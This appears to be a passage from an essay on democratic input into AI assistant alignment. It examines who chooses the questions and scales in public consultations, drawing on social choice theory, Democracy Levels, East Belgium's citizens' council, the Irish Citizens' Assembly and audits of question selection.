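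Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), who support the idea, call in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* for close attention to the conditions in which people produce or discover agreement. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, reports a related dilemma from the political scientist David van Mill. A very open discussion may not produce stable majorities, while a tightly controlled one may produce them but limit participants' freedom. A convener who keeps steering people back to caution and freedom could well produce single-peaked preferences, but these would be weak evidence that the public sees the dispute as one-dimensional.

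On this evidence, discussion weakens the third premise more than statistics can, because participants can object to an axis while talking but cannot change the questions in a questionnaire. How much it weakens the premise depends on whether the axis came from the participants, which researchers could test by varying the briefing paper and the discussion separately. They would randomly assign each small group one of three papers about the same possible assistants. One paper would organise the facts around caution and freedom, another would contrast minimal with engaged assistants, and a third would list the same facts in random order. Half the groups with each paper would discuss it, and the other half would only read it. Everyone would rank the assistants before and after, using descriptions that did not place them on a scale. Sixteen groups, as in New Haven, would be too few for six conditions,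 but Meta's 2022 poll had over 6,000 participants.

If the best-fitting order depended on which paper people had read, the organisers would have supplied the axis, and the third premise would hold. If groups with different papers reached the same order after discussion, while people who had only read the papers did not, the axis would have come from the participants, and the premise would fail for that dispute. If groups with the same paper settled on different orders more often than chance would explain, the organisers would have had little influence over the axis, but it would still have depended on who took part.

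## Who should define the domain

Participants can object to an axis while they talk, but by then someone has chosen the subject, invited them and written the briefing paper. Robert Dahl, whom Bachrach and Baratz had accused of overlooking this kind of power in New Haven, later made control of the agenda a criterion of democracy. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he wrote that the people alone should be able to settle "how matters are to be placed on the agenda". Because the criterion concerns how matters get there, the people can leave the drafting of questions to a committee if they chose that arrangement and can end it. But a convener who writes a question without being authorized to fails the test even if the question is fair, because only the people may decide how questions are set.

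Carpenter (2023), in *Agenda Democracy*, treats the matter as one of degree. Agenda democracy is the extent to which the agenda in force matches the one people want, and to which they can contest and change it. Carpenter offers three questions to ask of any regime, institution or organisation:

- How far is the agenda from the one people want, counting minorities with important interests at stake as well as the majority?
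- Do people have equal chances of placing an item on it, and can those whom it disadvantages contest it effectively?
- Is any gap between the two agendas temporary or lasting?

Most people may well care how cautious an assistant is, so the convener's scale could be close to the agenda they want. But a principal who objects to storing risky questions can't express that objection on the scale, and if the convener uses the same scale every year, the objection stays off the agenda.

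Adding an issue does not always make an agenda more democratic. Carpenter discusses one of Riker's examples of heresthetic, in which Senator Chauncey Depew of New York slowed a constitutional amendment for the popular election of US senators by attaching federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. Carpenter says Depew was advancing agenda democracy by putting race up for discussion if he was sincere, but was denying much of the public the simple vote it wanted if he was acting strategically, as Riker thought.

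### Whether the criterion applies to companies

Dahl was writing about states, which can compel people to obey and are hard to leave. A company can reply that anyone who dislikes its assistant may use another. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that an assistant that refuses to order meat coerces nobody who can easily use a different assistant or go to the shop, just as a vegan supermarket coerces nobody. This no longer holds if that assistant becomes the standard way to shop. It also no longer holds if every assistant has the same rule, which is why they recommend safeguards against AI systems that are too uniformly aligned.

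Being able to leave doesn't help people who are harmed by what an assistant tells someone else. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for making a decision democratically is stronger when the decision affects third parties, when those affected can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. By this standard, the public has a weak claim to decide how many warnings accompany advice on painkillers, because each user could choose that in a settings menu. It has a much stronger claim to help decide how much an assistant tells strangers about poisons.

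So the criterion applies to some of a company's decisions. It does not settle what gives any process the right to bind a private actor, a question Frazier (2026) poses to researchers in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*. A legislature could bind a developer by statute, and a developer could bind itself by contract. Without either, participants control the agenda only as long as the developer lets them.

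### How much power a developer gives away

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework measures how much decision-making power an authority, such as a company or regulator, has transferred to a democratic process. It is partly inspired by the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Who controls the remit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The authority |
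| 1 | Informs the authority's decision | The authority |
| 2 | Specifies a decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it in a way fixed beforehand | The authority |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision within its remit | The authority |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition occurs | The authority, which fixes the domain in advance |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | The democratic system, within its domain |

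The framework explicitly states that the authority chooses the remit at level 1. The entries for levels 2 and 3 are inferred from the fact that the authority still decides when to start a process.

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's public constitution at level 1, along with Meta's online deliberative polls. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by specifying in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the results, and level 3 by promising to adopt them. Neither step would have limited its power to choose the question. A convener who had promised to obey A, B and C's median could still get (5, 10) by fixing warnings at 10 and asking only about detail.

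Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content moderation, reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind Meta. Its policy opinions are only advisory, which puts them at level 1. Meta therefore gave up the final say on individual posts but kept control of its content rules. Ovadya and colleagues add that the board was not designed to represent the public. They also warn against moving to a higher level before a process is good enough, because the authority could be bound by a poorly made decision.

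### Developers and governments

Only the developer knows what its model can do, what a change would cost and which misuses it has already seen. OpenAI's internal review, for example, raised risks that its participants had overlooked. Ovadya and colleagues say that AI companies are closer to the context needed for informed decisions and can act faster than regulators. The developer also has to answer for the harm its assistant does, and it seems unfair to hold a company responsible for a question it could not influence.

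These arguments support giving the developer a say more than they support giving it control of the question. It could publish what it knows in a briefing paper for others to check. Its responsibility is a reason to let it refuse unlawful or dangerous results on grounds stated beforehand, as at level 2. Speed matters when a newly discovered flaw needs fixing that night, but hardly at all when choosing the subject of an annual consultation.

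Frazier objects to letting the developer define the domain, arguing that a small group of employees writes these companies' rules in private, and that this group is unrepresentative of the United States and even less representative of users worldwide. The developer can also benefit from its choice of axis and fallback while reporting everyone's views accurately, so participants can't tell from how it counted their answers whether it chose the question in good faith or for its own benefit.

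A government has a better claim to bind people who never agreed to take part. It can impose the same terms on every developer, it can protect third parties, and voters can remove it. However, Carpenter expects agendas in electoral democracies to be tightly controlled. Party leaders keep divisive issues away from a vote, as both main American parties once did with slavery. Lobbyists use up legislators' limited time, and business and wealthier interests are especially good at this. Officials often discard alternatives while writing detailed rules, long before the public hears of them.

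Governments have preferences about AI too. The White House's order on "woke AI" produced a neutrality scale with a label at only one end. A national government answers only to its own voters, while OpenAI's participants alone lived in 19 countries. Ovadya and colleagues add that some politicians want to entrench their own power, and that companies may be able to test new democratic procedures sooner than governments can. A legislature could avoid part of this problem by requiring someone independent to set the questions rather than setting them itself.

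### Letting participants choose the axis

If the participants set the question themselves, the complaint about stored data might be heard, and Dahl's criterion is met as directly as possible. But they need a procedure for choosing the question, and somebody has to choose that procedure. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. A free and equal vote rests on assumptions about freedom and equality, and if some people can reasonably reject those assumptions, the vote can't be justified to them.

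To see whether this is a practical difficulty, suppose A, B and C vote on three axes, knowing what each axis would produce. The endpoints in the table are rounded.

| Axis | Runs from | Result | A's ranking | B's ranking | C's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Caution to freedom" | (0, 10) to (10, 0) | (6.5, 3.5) | Third | First | Second |
| "Few to many warnings" | (4.6, 0) to (6.1, 10) | (5.6, 6.5) | Second | Third | First |
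| "Brief to thorough" | (0, 2.7) to (10, 8.7) | (3.8, 5) | First | Second | Third |

C is the median principal on the first two axes and A on the third. Each axis leads to a different one of the three packages that defeated one another in a cycle, so votes between the axes also form a cycle. A and C vote to replace "caution to freedom" with "few to many warnings". A and B then replace that with "brief to thorough", and B and C bring back "caution to freedom". If the group votes between two axes and then between the winner and the remaining axis, the axis introduced last wins, so the person who arranges the votes decides the outcome.

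Other rules don't help. Each axis has one first place, one second and one third, so counting first choices gives a tie, and so does awarding points for each place. The principals can't use the median either, because they would first have to arrange the axes in a line. Whichever axis they put in the middle, one of them ranks it last, so her preferences have two peaks.

In a 1980 reply to Shepsle's work on stable procedures, Riker argued that people also have preferences about rules, because they can see what the rules lead to. He concluded that if their preferences about policy have no stable outcome, neither do their preferences about institutions, and losers will eventually try to change the rules. He accepted that institutions usually last longer than individual decisions, but thought this only postponed the problem.

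The example supports Riker only if the principals can predict the results. A can't know that "brief to thorough" suits her best unless she knows roughly where B and C stand. If the group chose an axis before anyone revealed a position, she would have to judge it on other grounds, such as whether it covered her main concerns. The three might still disagree, but their preferences about axes would no longer have to match their preferences about packages.

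The number and spread of the principals also matter. If a million of them are spread evenly around (5, 5), then (5, 5) defeats every other package. An axis that fixes warnings at 2 leads to (5, 2), so a majority would prefer any axis through (5, 5). A vote on the axis then prevents the manipulation, which a large number of participants can't do by itself. But if the million form three equal camps at A's, B's and C's ideal points, the cycle returns. The regress is therefore most serious where the public has split into several camps, none of them a majority.

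Even there, procedures need not all be equally arbitrary. The three principals could draw one of the axes by lot, which would favour nobody, or agree to ask about detail and warnings separately. A regress can stop at a procedure that people have good reason to accept, even if they could imagine another. Steingrüber and Baum themselves say that their problem is not a conclusive argument. People who are uncertain about most moral questions may still be fairly sure that coercion needs justifying, and they can start from that.

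Refusing to restrict the agenda doesn't avoid the regress either. No group can consider everything at once, and A, B and C could end up with almost any outcome if proposals were unlimited. Carpenter says that restriction by itself is not undemocratic, and that leaving some issues off the agenda can serve the public better. A restriction should be judged by whether the people who lose from it can get it changed.

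### A council that sets the question for others

Another option is to have one body choose the question and a different body answer it, so that whoever writes the question has less to gain from slanting it. The German-speaking Community of Belgium (Ostbelgien) has worked this way since 2019, when it had about 77,000 inhabitants. It has its own parliament, with powers over matters such as health and education. Niessen and Reuchamps, who helped design the system, report in *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly* (2019) that one of the parties' concerns from the start was who should choose the subjects.

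A permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people picks a topic, and a new citizens' assembly, drawn by lot, works out recommendations. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) explains that a parliamentary employee also draws the council's members by lot, from people who have already served in an assembly. The eighth assembly began in September 2026 with about 30 members and five meetings to discuss land use, according to *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet*, a report by the regional broadcaster BRF.

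According to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, two council members acting together, a parliamentary group, the government or any resident can propose a topic. The rules for proposals directly affect the choice of axis. Bürgerdialog's *Regeln* state that a topic should be a problem with several possible solutions, not an either/or or yes/no question. It should also fall within the Community's powers and affect as many residents as possible. Someone who wanted the assembly to choose between "caution" and "freedom" would have to rephrase the question.

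Accounts differ on who writes the final wording of an assembly's question. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* says that the assembly does. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, who observed the first two assemblies, say in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies* that the council phrases the issue. A parliamentary press release, PDG's *Bürgerdialog* (2025), supports the second account. It gave the seventh assembly's full question, about how politicians can make old age attractive and enriching, before the organisers had sent out the invitations. An assembly may still be able to reword the question it is given.

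The recommendations don't bind the parliament. Clarenne's *The German-language citizens' dialogue from a legal perspective* describes the assemblies as having new procedural rights, though they can't make decisions. Politicians must give a reasoned response to each recommendation and report publicly on progress within a year. Gebauer and colleagues sorted the politicians' responses to the first two assemblies.

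| Response | Care | Inclusive education |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted unchanged | 2 | 6 |
| Adopted with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
| Adopted with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| Described as already existing | 4 | 5 |
| Refused | 0 | 9 |

Politicians adopted only 8 of the 44 recommendations unchanged, often ones that matched reforms they were already planning. Some of their major changes to the others reversed the direction of the original proposal. The pandemic had interrupted both assemblies, which may have weakened their proposals, and the later record looks better. Parliament took up 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies in some form, 20 of them on housing. Carnegie UK also credits citizens with a ban on smartphones in schools, which took effect in 2025. One assembly had proposed it in part in 2022, and a later group proposed it in full. Still, a parliament that lets citizens set the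 question keeps much of its power if it can choose which of their recommendations to adopt.

In March 2022, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* said that politicians had no control over the topics. The parliament later amended the law and took back some of that control. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*, report that at least one topic must now come from the parliament's Bureau, where the political groups settle the parliamentary agenda. Pesch, reporting on the vote for BRF, wrote that the Bureau can propose topics but the council will choose from three proposals. The two accounts are consistent if the Bureau offers three topics and the council picks one, which would make the Bureau an agenda setter for that assembly. Velghe and colleagues see a benefit in letting citizens advise on laws that politicians are about to write, but say that the parliament's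 control needs watching.

This is roughly what Riker predicted, since a group that had lost influence under the rules was able to change them. But it took about five years, and the same amendment made the system more open by removing the requirement that each public proposal have 100 signatures, which residents had rarely managed to collect. In November 2026, the council invited all residents to propose topics for the 2027 assembly and vote on them. BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027* says the council will take the votes into account when it chooses a topic.

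In the German city of Aachen, residents choose the topic in an online survey, and an advisory committee only breaks ties, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*. This gives a small group less control over the topic, but an issue that matters greatly to a few people will seldom win. East Belgium's council could choose such an issue despite a low vote, though the rule that topics should affect as many residents as possible discourages it.

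East Belgium combines features of low and high Democracy Levels. Its recommendations are advisory, as at level 1, but the law requires regular assemblies and citizens choose most of the topics, powers that Ovadya and colleagues associate with levels 4 and 5. An AI developer could copy this without accepting binding results. It would promise to hold a consultation every year, let a council of former participants choose the subject, and respond publicly to each recommendation. Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer their participants any of these commitments.

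### Councils for AI and their critics

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) would extend public control beyond a model's written rules to many other decisions. They list points in the development of an AI system at which the people affected could have a say, starting with whether to build it for a given use and later including the choice of training data, labels and objectives. Some groups' views may deserve more weight at one point than at another, and Bachmann and colleagues want these weights set democratically too, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. They fear that technical arguments could otherwise override what the public said.

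Anthropic's public constitution partly supports this fear, because the model's balance between helpfulness and caution depended on how much weight engineers gave to one kind of training data. A council could not sensibly have chosen that weight, but it could have asked the engineers to show participants several versions of the model and let them choose one. Bachmann and colleagues leave the design of such bodies to others, so someone would still have to decide who picks the experts.

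*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a citizens' assembly on how fast the most powerful AI should advance. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for a slower pace and promised outside evaluators close access to their systems. Landemore and Tang compare the companies to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each company would rather slow down with the others than race, but it will slow down only if it trusts them to do the same.

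Their argument gives developers a selfish reason to let someone else define the scale. If companies engage the evaluators and write the risk thresholds, the evaluations can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, even if the thresholds are sensible. But "pace" is already an axis, running from slower to faster. People who mainly care about who owns powerful AI, or who think nobody should build it, would need the right to change the assembly's remit before it could consider their views.

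An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects to the whole approach, arguing that enthusiasm for randomly chosen assemblies assumes disinterested individuals who reason their way to agreement, and therefore reflects a wish for democracy without politics. In practice, people form their views in groups and compete for power, and they accept losing because they expect another chance to win. Parties, unions and movements keep that competition going, but an assembly disbands after a few weekends, while a developer's lawyers and engineers remain.

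East Belgium's council partly answers this objection. It is permanent, replaces only a third of its members after each assembly, and meets ministers to follow up on recommendations. But its members lack the backing of an organisation that could punish politicians for ignoring them.

The essay's example is the American algorithm that decides which patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to make room for patients and donor families, who understood fairness differently. Reaching a compromise that most could accept took ten years. The participants kept returning to the argument because they had a direct interest in the outcome, whereas a random sample of the public would have had little reason to do so. A council for AI could likewise let patients' groups or unions propose topics alongside individual users.

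Ten years is far too long for most decisions about an assistant, and East Belgium's procedure is also slow. The call for topics that opened in November 2026 leads to an assembly in autumn 2027, and the parliament has up to a year after its first response to report on progress. A developer may replace its model several times in that period. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public input. One way to divide the work is by urgency. The developer could deal with urgent faults and report on them afterwards, while a council set the questions that will outlast any one model, such as what the company stores and which risks strangers should have to bear. Someone other than the developer would have to decide what counts as urgent, because otherwise the developer could regain control of the agenda by calling any question urgent.

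## How participants can challenge the framing

Even a council of former participants will sometimes choose a bad question, and most developers have no such council. Participants therefore need ways to object to the question. They could amend the proposal, submit their own questions, refuse to use the scale, or ask what result the same answers would have produced on a different scale.

### Amending the proposal

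In the example of the five principals with favourite points at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the fallback is 2 and the developer wants 9. Under a closed rule, the principals can only accept or reject a proposal, and the developer gets 8. Under an open rule, anyone can propose an amendment before the final vote. The principal at 5 proposes replacing 8 with 5, and wins with the votes of the principals at 2 and 4. No further amendment can defeat 5, and everyone except the principal at 2 prefers it to the fallback. The result would also be 5 if the fallback were 0, so the developer no longer gains from a bad fallback.

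This works only if amendments can cover the whole scale. If the developer accepts only amendments between 7 and 9, the group ends at 7. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) explains that the US House of Representatives uses open rules, closed rules and "structured" rules, which allow only specified amendments. With an unrestricted right to amend, participants could also challenge the endpoints by proposing a point beyond the scale, or the axis by adding a promise to delete stored questions. But once packages differ in several respects, there may be no point like 5 where amendments stop. A, B and C could keep amending indefinitely, and the result would depend on when the voting ended.

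Opponents can also use an amendment to defeat a proposal. Suppose the group is about to adopt 5, and the principal at 2 proposes that the assistant should also check every user's identity. The principals at 4 and 5 like the idea, so the amendment passes by three votes to two. The principals at 7 and 9 dislike identity checks so much that they now prefer the fallback to the amended proposal, and they join the principal at 2 to vote it down. The tactic fails if the principals at 4 and 5 anticipate this.

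David Baron and John Ferejohn compared the two rules in 1989, in a model of a legislature dividing a fixed sum by majority vote. A randomly chosen member makes the first proposal. Under the closed rule, members vote on it at once. If they reject it, a new proposer is chosen at random, and the delay makes the sum worth less. Under the open rule, a second randomly chosen member either endorses the proposal, sending it to a vote, or offers an amendment. If there is an amendment, the members choose between the two versions, and the winner goes through another round. In the model, the closed rule leads to immediate agreement and a large share for the proposer, while the open rule leads to more equal shares but some delay.

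In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested this with groups of five people dividing $25, which shrank by a fifth with each round of delay. In theory, a proposer under the closed rule should keep $17. A member who refuses can expect, on average, a fifth of the remaining $20, so the proposer can buy the two votes needed for $4 each. In practice, successful proposers kept an average of $8.30 under the closed rule and $6.21 under the open rule. In the last five rounds of voting in each session, proposers offered the two worst-treated members a total of $3.29 under the closed rule and $7.06 under the open rule. The right to amend protected people outside the winning coalition but slowed agreement. About a quarter of first proposals failed to pass immediately under the open rule, compared with 4 per cent under the closed rule.

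Britz and Gersbach argue that Baron and Ferejohn, in their 1989 analysis, underestimated the delay by assuming that a member who would amend a proposal, given the chance, would also vote against it. She might still vote for it to avoid waiting, so the proposer needs to please only a few potential endorsers. In a legislature of 51 whose members hardly mind waiting, only 7 of the other 50 would endorse a typical proposal, instead of 25, and agreement takes about six extra rounds instead of one. The proposer's share is still much smaller than under the closed rule, at 27 per cent instead of 51. But if each round of delay halves the value of the sum, everyone can expect to do worse under the open rule, including the members it should protect.

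Dividing money is a hard case because no division defeats all the others, whereas amendments on a single scale can settle on a position that does. Delay could still matter in a consultation, because principals who badly want a decision before a product's release might accept 8 instead of waiting for somebody to propose 5. Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small, representative committee amend the proposal under an open rule before the whole body votes on it under a closed rule. A developer could do the same with a randomly chosen panel, as long as the developer doesn't pick its members.

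### Letting participants write the questions

Participants can also propose the questions, but a few hundred people will propose far more than anyone can use, so somebody has to choose among them. Justified representation, a standard from voting theory, limits how one-sided that choice can be. If organisers select k questions for n participants, any group of n/k participants with shared preferences should get at least one question that represents it.

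With 100 participants and 5 questions, the standard covers groups of at least 20. Suppose 80 people care most about how much detail an assistant gives, and 20 about how long the developer stores what they ask it. Four questions about detail and one about storage would meet the standard, but five about detail would not. If only 19 people cared about storage, the standard would not guarantee them a question.

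De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, turned this into a way of auditing real events. In their version, a group has a valid complaint if its least enthusiastic member likes some omitted question more than its most satisfied member likes anything on the list. If c is the size of the largest group with such a complaint, the list's score is

score = c × k/n

A score of 1 or more is a failure. In the example, leaving out all 20 people who care about storage gives a score of 1. If the largest group with a complaint had 10 members, the score would be 0.5.

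The audit covered twelve sessions from deliberative polls run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which participants proposed questions for a panel of experts and a moderator chose which ones to ask. Eight sessions were about American political reform, and the other four, whose scores are in the table, came from Meta's forums on generative AI. The algorithm searched the participants' own questions for the most representative list, and the language model wrote new questions summarising those questions.

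| Session | Proposed | Chosen | Moderator | Random choice (average) | Algorithm | Language model (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots, 2023 | 293 | 11 | 2.23 | 1.27 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| AI chatbots, 2023 | 272 | 9 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| AI agents, 2024 | 164 | 8 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| AI agents, 2024 | 175 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

Moderators' lists of questions failed the audit in six of the twelve sessions, including two of the four on AI, although they did better than a random choice in nine. In the first chatbot session, a group of about 60 people had a valid complaint, more than twice the 27 needed to be entitled to a question. In every session, the algorithm found a list that passed. The language model's average score passed in nine sessions, and the best of its 100 attempts passed in all twelve.

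The audit probably makes moderators look worse than they were. De and colleagues had no record of what participants thought of each other's questions, so they assumed that people like a question to the extent that it resembles the one they proposed, and used software to compare the questions' meanings. The algorithm was bound to do well on this measure because it searched for the list with the best score. Moderators may also have had good reasons to skip a popular question, such as the experts being unable to answer it. When De and colleagues rescored the algorithm's lists with two other pieces of software, every list still passed, so the result isn't specific to one program, though it still depends on the assumption that people like questions that resemble their own.

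Questions to experts affect what participants learn, not what they vote on. But a convener could use the same standard to choose several scales for a ballot, and the 20 people worried about storage would then get one of the five. This would give participants more control over the axis than OpenAI's write-in criteria, which other participants never saw, but it wouldn't give them control over the fallback.

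The standard also has a loophole. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that if organisers have to select seven opinions, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy it, so they can choose the other five freely. Organisers could include one vague question that nearly everybody likes, such as whether an assistant should be safe, and use the remaining places for their own purposes. A stricter version mostly closes the loophole by requiring each selected opinion to represent about the same number of people.

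### Refusing the question

A ballot could include a box for people who think the scale doesn't let them express their main concern. If enough participants tick it, say a fifth, the convener would have to withdraw the question and write another. People could use the box to object to the axis, the endpoints or the fallback, but the convener can't tell from a tick which one they object to, so the ballot also needs a space for reasons.

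Something close to this happened in Ireland, where parliament had asked a Citizens' Assembly to make recommendations on the Eighth Amendment, the part of the constitution that gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. The official transcript of the Citizens' Assembly (2017) covers its final weekend on the subject, when about 90 members voted. The organisers had drafted a series of ballots from members' earlier suggestions, and the chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, invited members to suggest changes to the wording before they voted.

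The last draft listed eight reasons for which abortion might be lawful, with separate lines for a serious risk to a woman's physical health and to her mental health. Several members objected to the distinction. One said the form gave her no way to show that she regarded both as simply health. The organisers would not merge the two lines, because a majority could then have prevented other members from expressing a distinction they believed in. Instead, they added lines that referred only to health, and a separate question on whether to distinguish between physical and mental health at all. Of those who gave an opinion, 72 per cent said no.

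Members also added socio-economic reasons, and the final ballot listed thirteen reasons instead of eight. An adviser had said the draft already covered such reasons under abortion "on request", which members renamed "no restriction as to reasons". But the vote showed a difference in support that the original ballot would not have shown. Of the members who gave an opinion, 72 per cent would allow abortion for socio-economic reasons and 64 per cent would allow it whatever the reason, in both cases mostly with a limit of 12 or 22 weeks.

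Laffoy still decided which challenges could succeed. On an earlier ballot, members voted to add a reference to the rights of the pregnant woman, but Laffoy refused to let them vote on deleting "any rights of the unborn" from one of the options. The legal advisers had warned that the deletion would leave parliament's powers unclear.

Laffoy also refused to repeat a vote in which members had chosen to replace or amend the provision instead of simply repealing it. As The Journal reported, nobody had changed the wording of that ballot. After the vote, a member said 13 others worried that the organisers had overemphasised the legal uncertainty of repeal, but Laffoy replied that the explanation had not been misleading. Amnesty International's *Organisation concerned at gaps in tomorrow's draft ballot paper options* made a similar complaint that weekend, and gave the result of the vote as 50 to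 39.

One member proposed something like a threshold for refusal. The assembly would drop the distinction between physical and mental health if most people chose "prefer not to state an opinion" on the separate lines for each. Laffoy answered that this would require new voting rules, because the existing ones excluded those answers when calculating a majority. A developer that wants refusals to count must decide that beforehand.

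Refusal is easy to abuse if the fallback stands while the convener writes a new question. With a fallback of 2 and a threshold of one fifth, the principal at 2 can block the median result of 5 by ticking the box, even if she has no complaint about the scale. A threshold of two fifths would stop her, because the principal at 4 prefers 5 to 2 and wouldn't join her. But the 20 people in 100 who care about storage would also fall short of it. A better solution is to keep the lower threshold and apply the median result until the new question is ready, so that a false complaint brings no immediate benefit.

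### Running the answers again on other axes

A convener can also keep the question and publish the results that the same answers would have produced under different questions. For A, B and C, this means listing (6.5, 3.5), (5, 5) and (5, 2) beside the axes that lead to them, and reporting that two defensible axes can give results 3 points apart. If all the results had been within half a point of each other, a complaint about the axis would have been much weaker.

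The convener can make this comparison only if it collects enough information in the first place. A's mark of 0.20 on "caution to freedom" fits any ideal point on the line from (0, 6) to (4, 10). Depending on which of these is hers, her mark on "minimal to engaged" could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The convener therefore needs:

- each principal's preferred level of every attribute, including those left off the scale, and how much each one matters to her
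- whether her answer on one attribute depends on another, as it does for someone who wants strong warnings only if the assistant gives dangerous detail
- answers from randomly chosen groups who saw different endpoints, because nobody can calculate how a person would have responded to a scale she never saw
- which proposals she would accept under each of several fallbacks
- everyone's individual answers, with names removed, so that outsiders can check the calculations.

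The choice of fallback can affect the outcome as much as the choice of axis. A convener who knew only the principals' favourite points could calculate what a developer would get under each fallback only by assuming that each principal minds an assistant that is too permissive exactly as much as one that is too cautious. Asking the principals which proposals they would accept avoids that assumption.

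Researchers have already run such checks. When Gelauff recalculated the opinion groups in Polis conversations from the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 cases. OpenAI published the CoVal data so that others could try different ways of combining the ratings. In both cases the votes or ratings had already been collected, so these examples don't show whether a convener who had to publish such a comparison would choose a fairer axis from the start.

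Both conveners and critics could abuse the choice of rival axes. A convener could pick rivals that hardly differ from the original and announce that the result is robust. A critic who tries enough axes could get almost any result. The convener can reduce both problems by publishing a short list of rival axes before collecting any answers. Participants could nominate axes for the list, and justified representation could be the standard for choosing among them.

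### What it costs to reopen the question

The single scale was attractive because nobody could gain by misreporting a preference. That guarantee can fail once people's answers also influence which scale the convener uses.

Suppose the convener asks A, B and C for their ideal points, works out the result on each of the three axes, and adopts the result with the smallest total distance from the reported points. B could report her ideal point as (7, 1) when it is actually (5, 1).

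| Axis | Total distance if B is honest | Total distance if B reports (7, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Caution to freedom" | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| "Minimal to engaged" | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Detail only, with warnings fixed at 2 | 13.4 | 13.3 |

If B is honest, the convener adopts (5, 5), which is 4 points from what she wants. If she exaggerates, the convener switches to (6.5, 3.5), which is only 2.9 points away. She couldn't have gained by lying if the convener had fixed any one of these axes in advance. She gains here because her answer also helps choose the axis.

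The obvious remedy is to finish hearing challenges before anybody reports a preference. Participants would first debate and amend the axis, the endpoints and the fallback. The convener would then fix all three, collect the marks and apply the median. B could still argue for whichever axis she expected to suit her, but she would have to guess where A and C stood. The regress over who chooses the procedure would remain. The Irish assembly followed this order within each ballot but not across the whole weekend. Members argued about the wording of later ballots after learning the results of earlier ones, which some were unhappy with.

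A convener could separate the two stages further by randomly assigning half the participants to choose the question and the other half to answer it. Those who answered would have no influence over the axis, and so no reason to misreport their views. The convener could also reserve comparisons with rival axes for improving the next consultation. Returning participants might still distort their answers to influence the next axis, but recruiting new people each time would prevent this.

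A guarantee against exaggeration is of little use if the question is bad. A developer can't learn anything about storage from honest marks on a scale from caution to freedom. Losing the guarantee matters mainly when many people exaggerate together, because one person's exaggeration will rarely change the result among thousands of participants.

Organised groups can study a draft closely, write amendments and ask their supporters to tick the refusal box. In Ireland, two members complained about lobbying inside the assembly just before a vote. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia, 1992) models a similar problem in referendums, where a group puts one alternative to voters who know the present policy but are unsure what the alternative contains. If voters learn nothing more, they can end up choosing between the present policy and the group's favourite, which may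 both be far from what most of them want.

Lupia found that easily obtained information can help these voters. If they see that the group spent a lot to force a vote, they can infer that it expects to gain a good deal from the change. A reliable endorser can also help by telling them which side of the present policy the alternative is on. A convener could therefore publish who wrote and paid for each challenge, and what well-known organisations with opposing views think of it. Lupia assumes that the endorser is fully informed and perfectly reliable, which is optimistic for a dispute about AI.

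Requiring money or substantial effort to file a challenge would give participants this kind of information and discourage frivolous objections, but it would also exclude people without money or staff. East Belgium's old signature requirement similarly kept out most residents' proposals. A convener could instead let a small random group of participants decide which challenges deserve a vote. Banning challenges wouldn't keep organised interests out of the process, because the developer would still write the question and has more staff and information than any group of participants.
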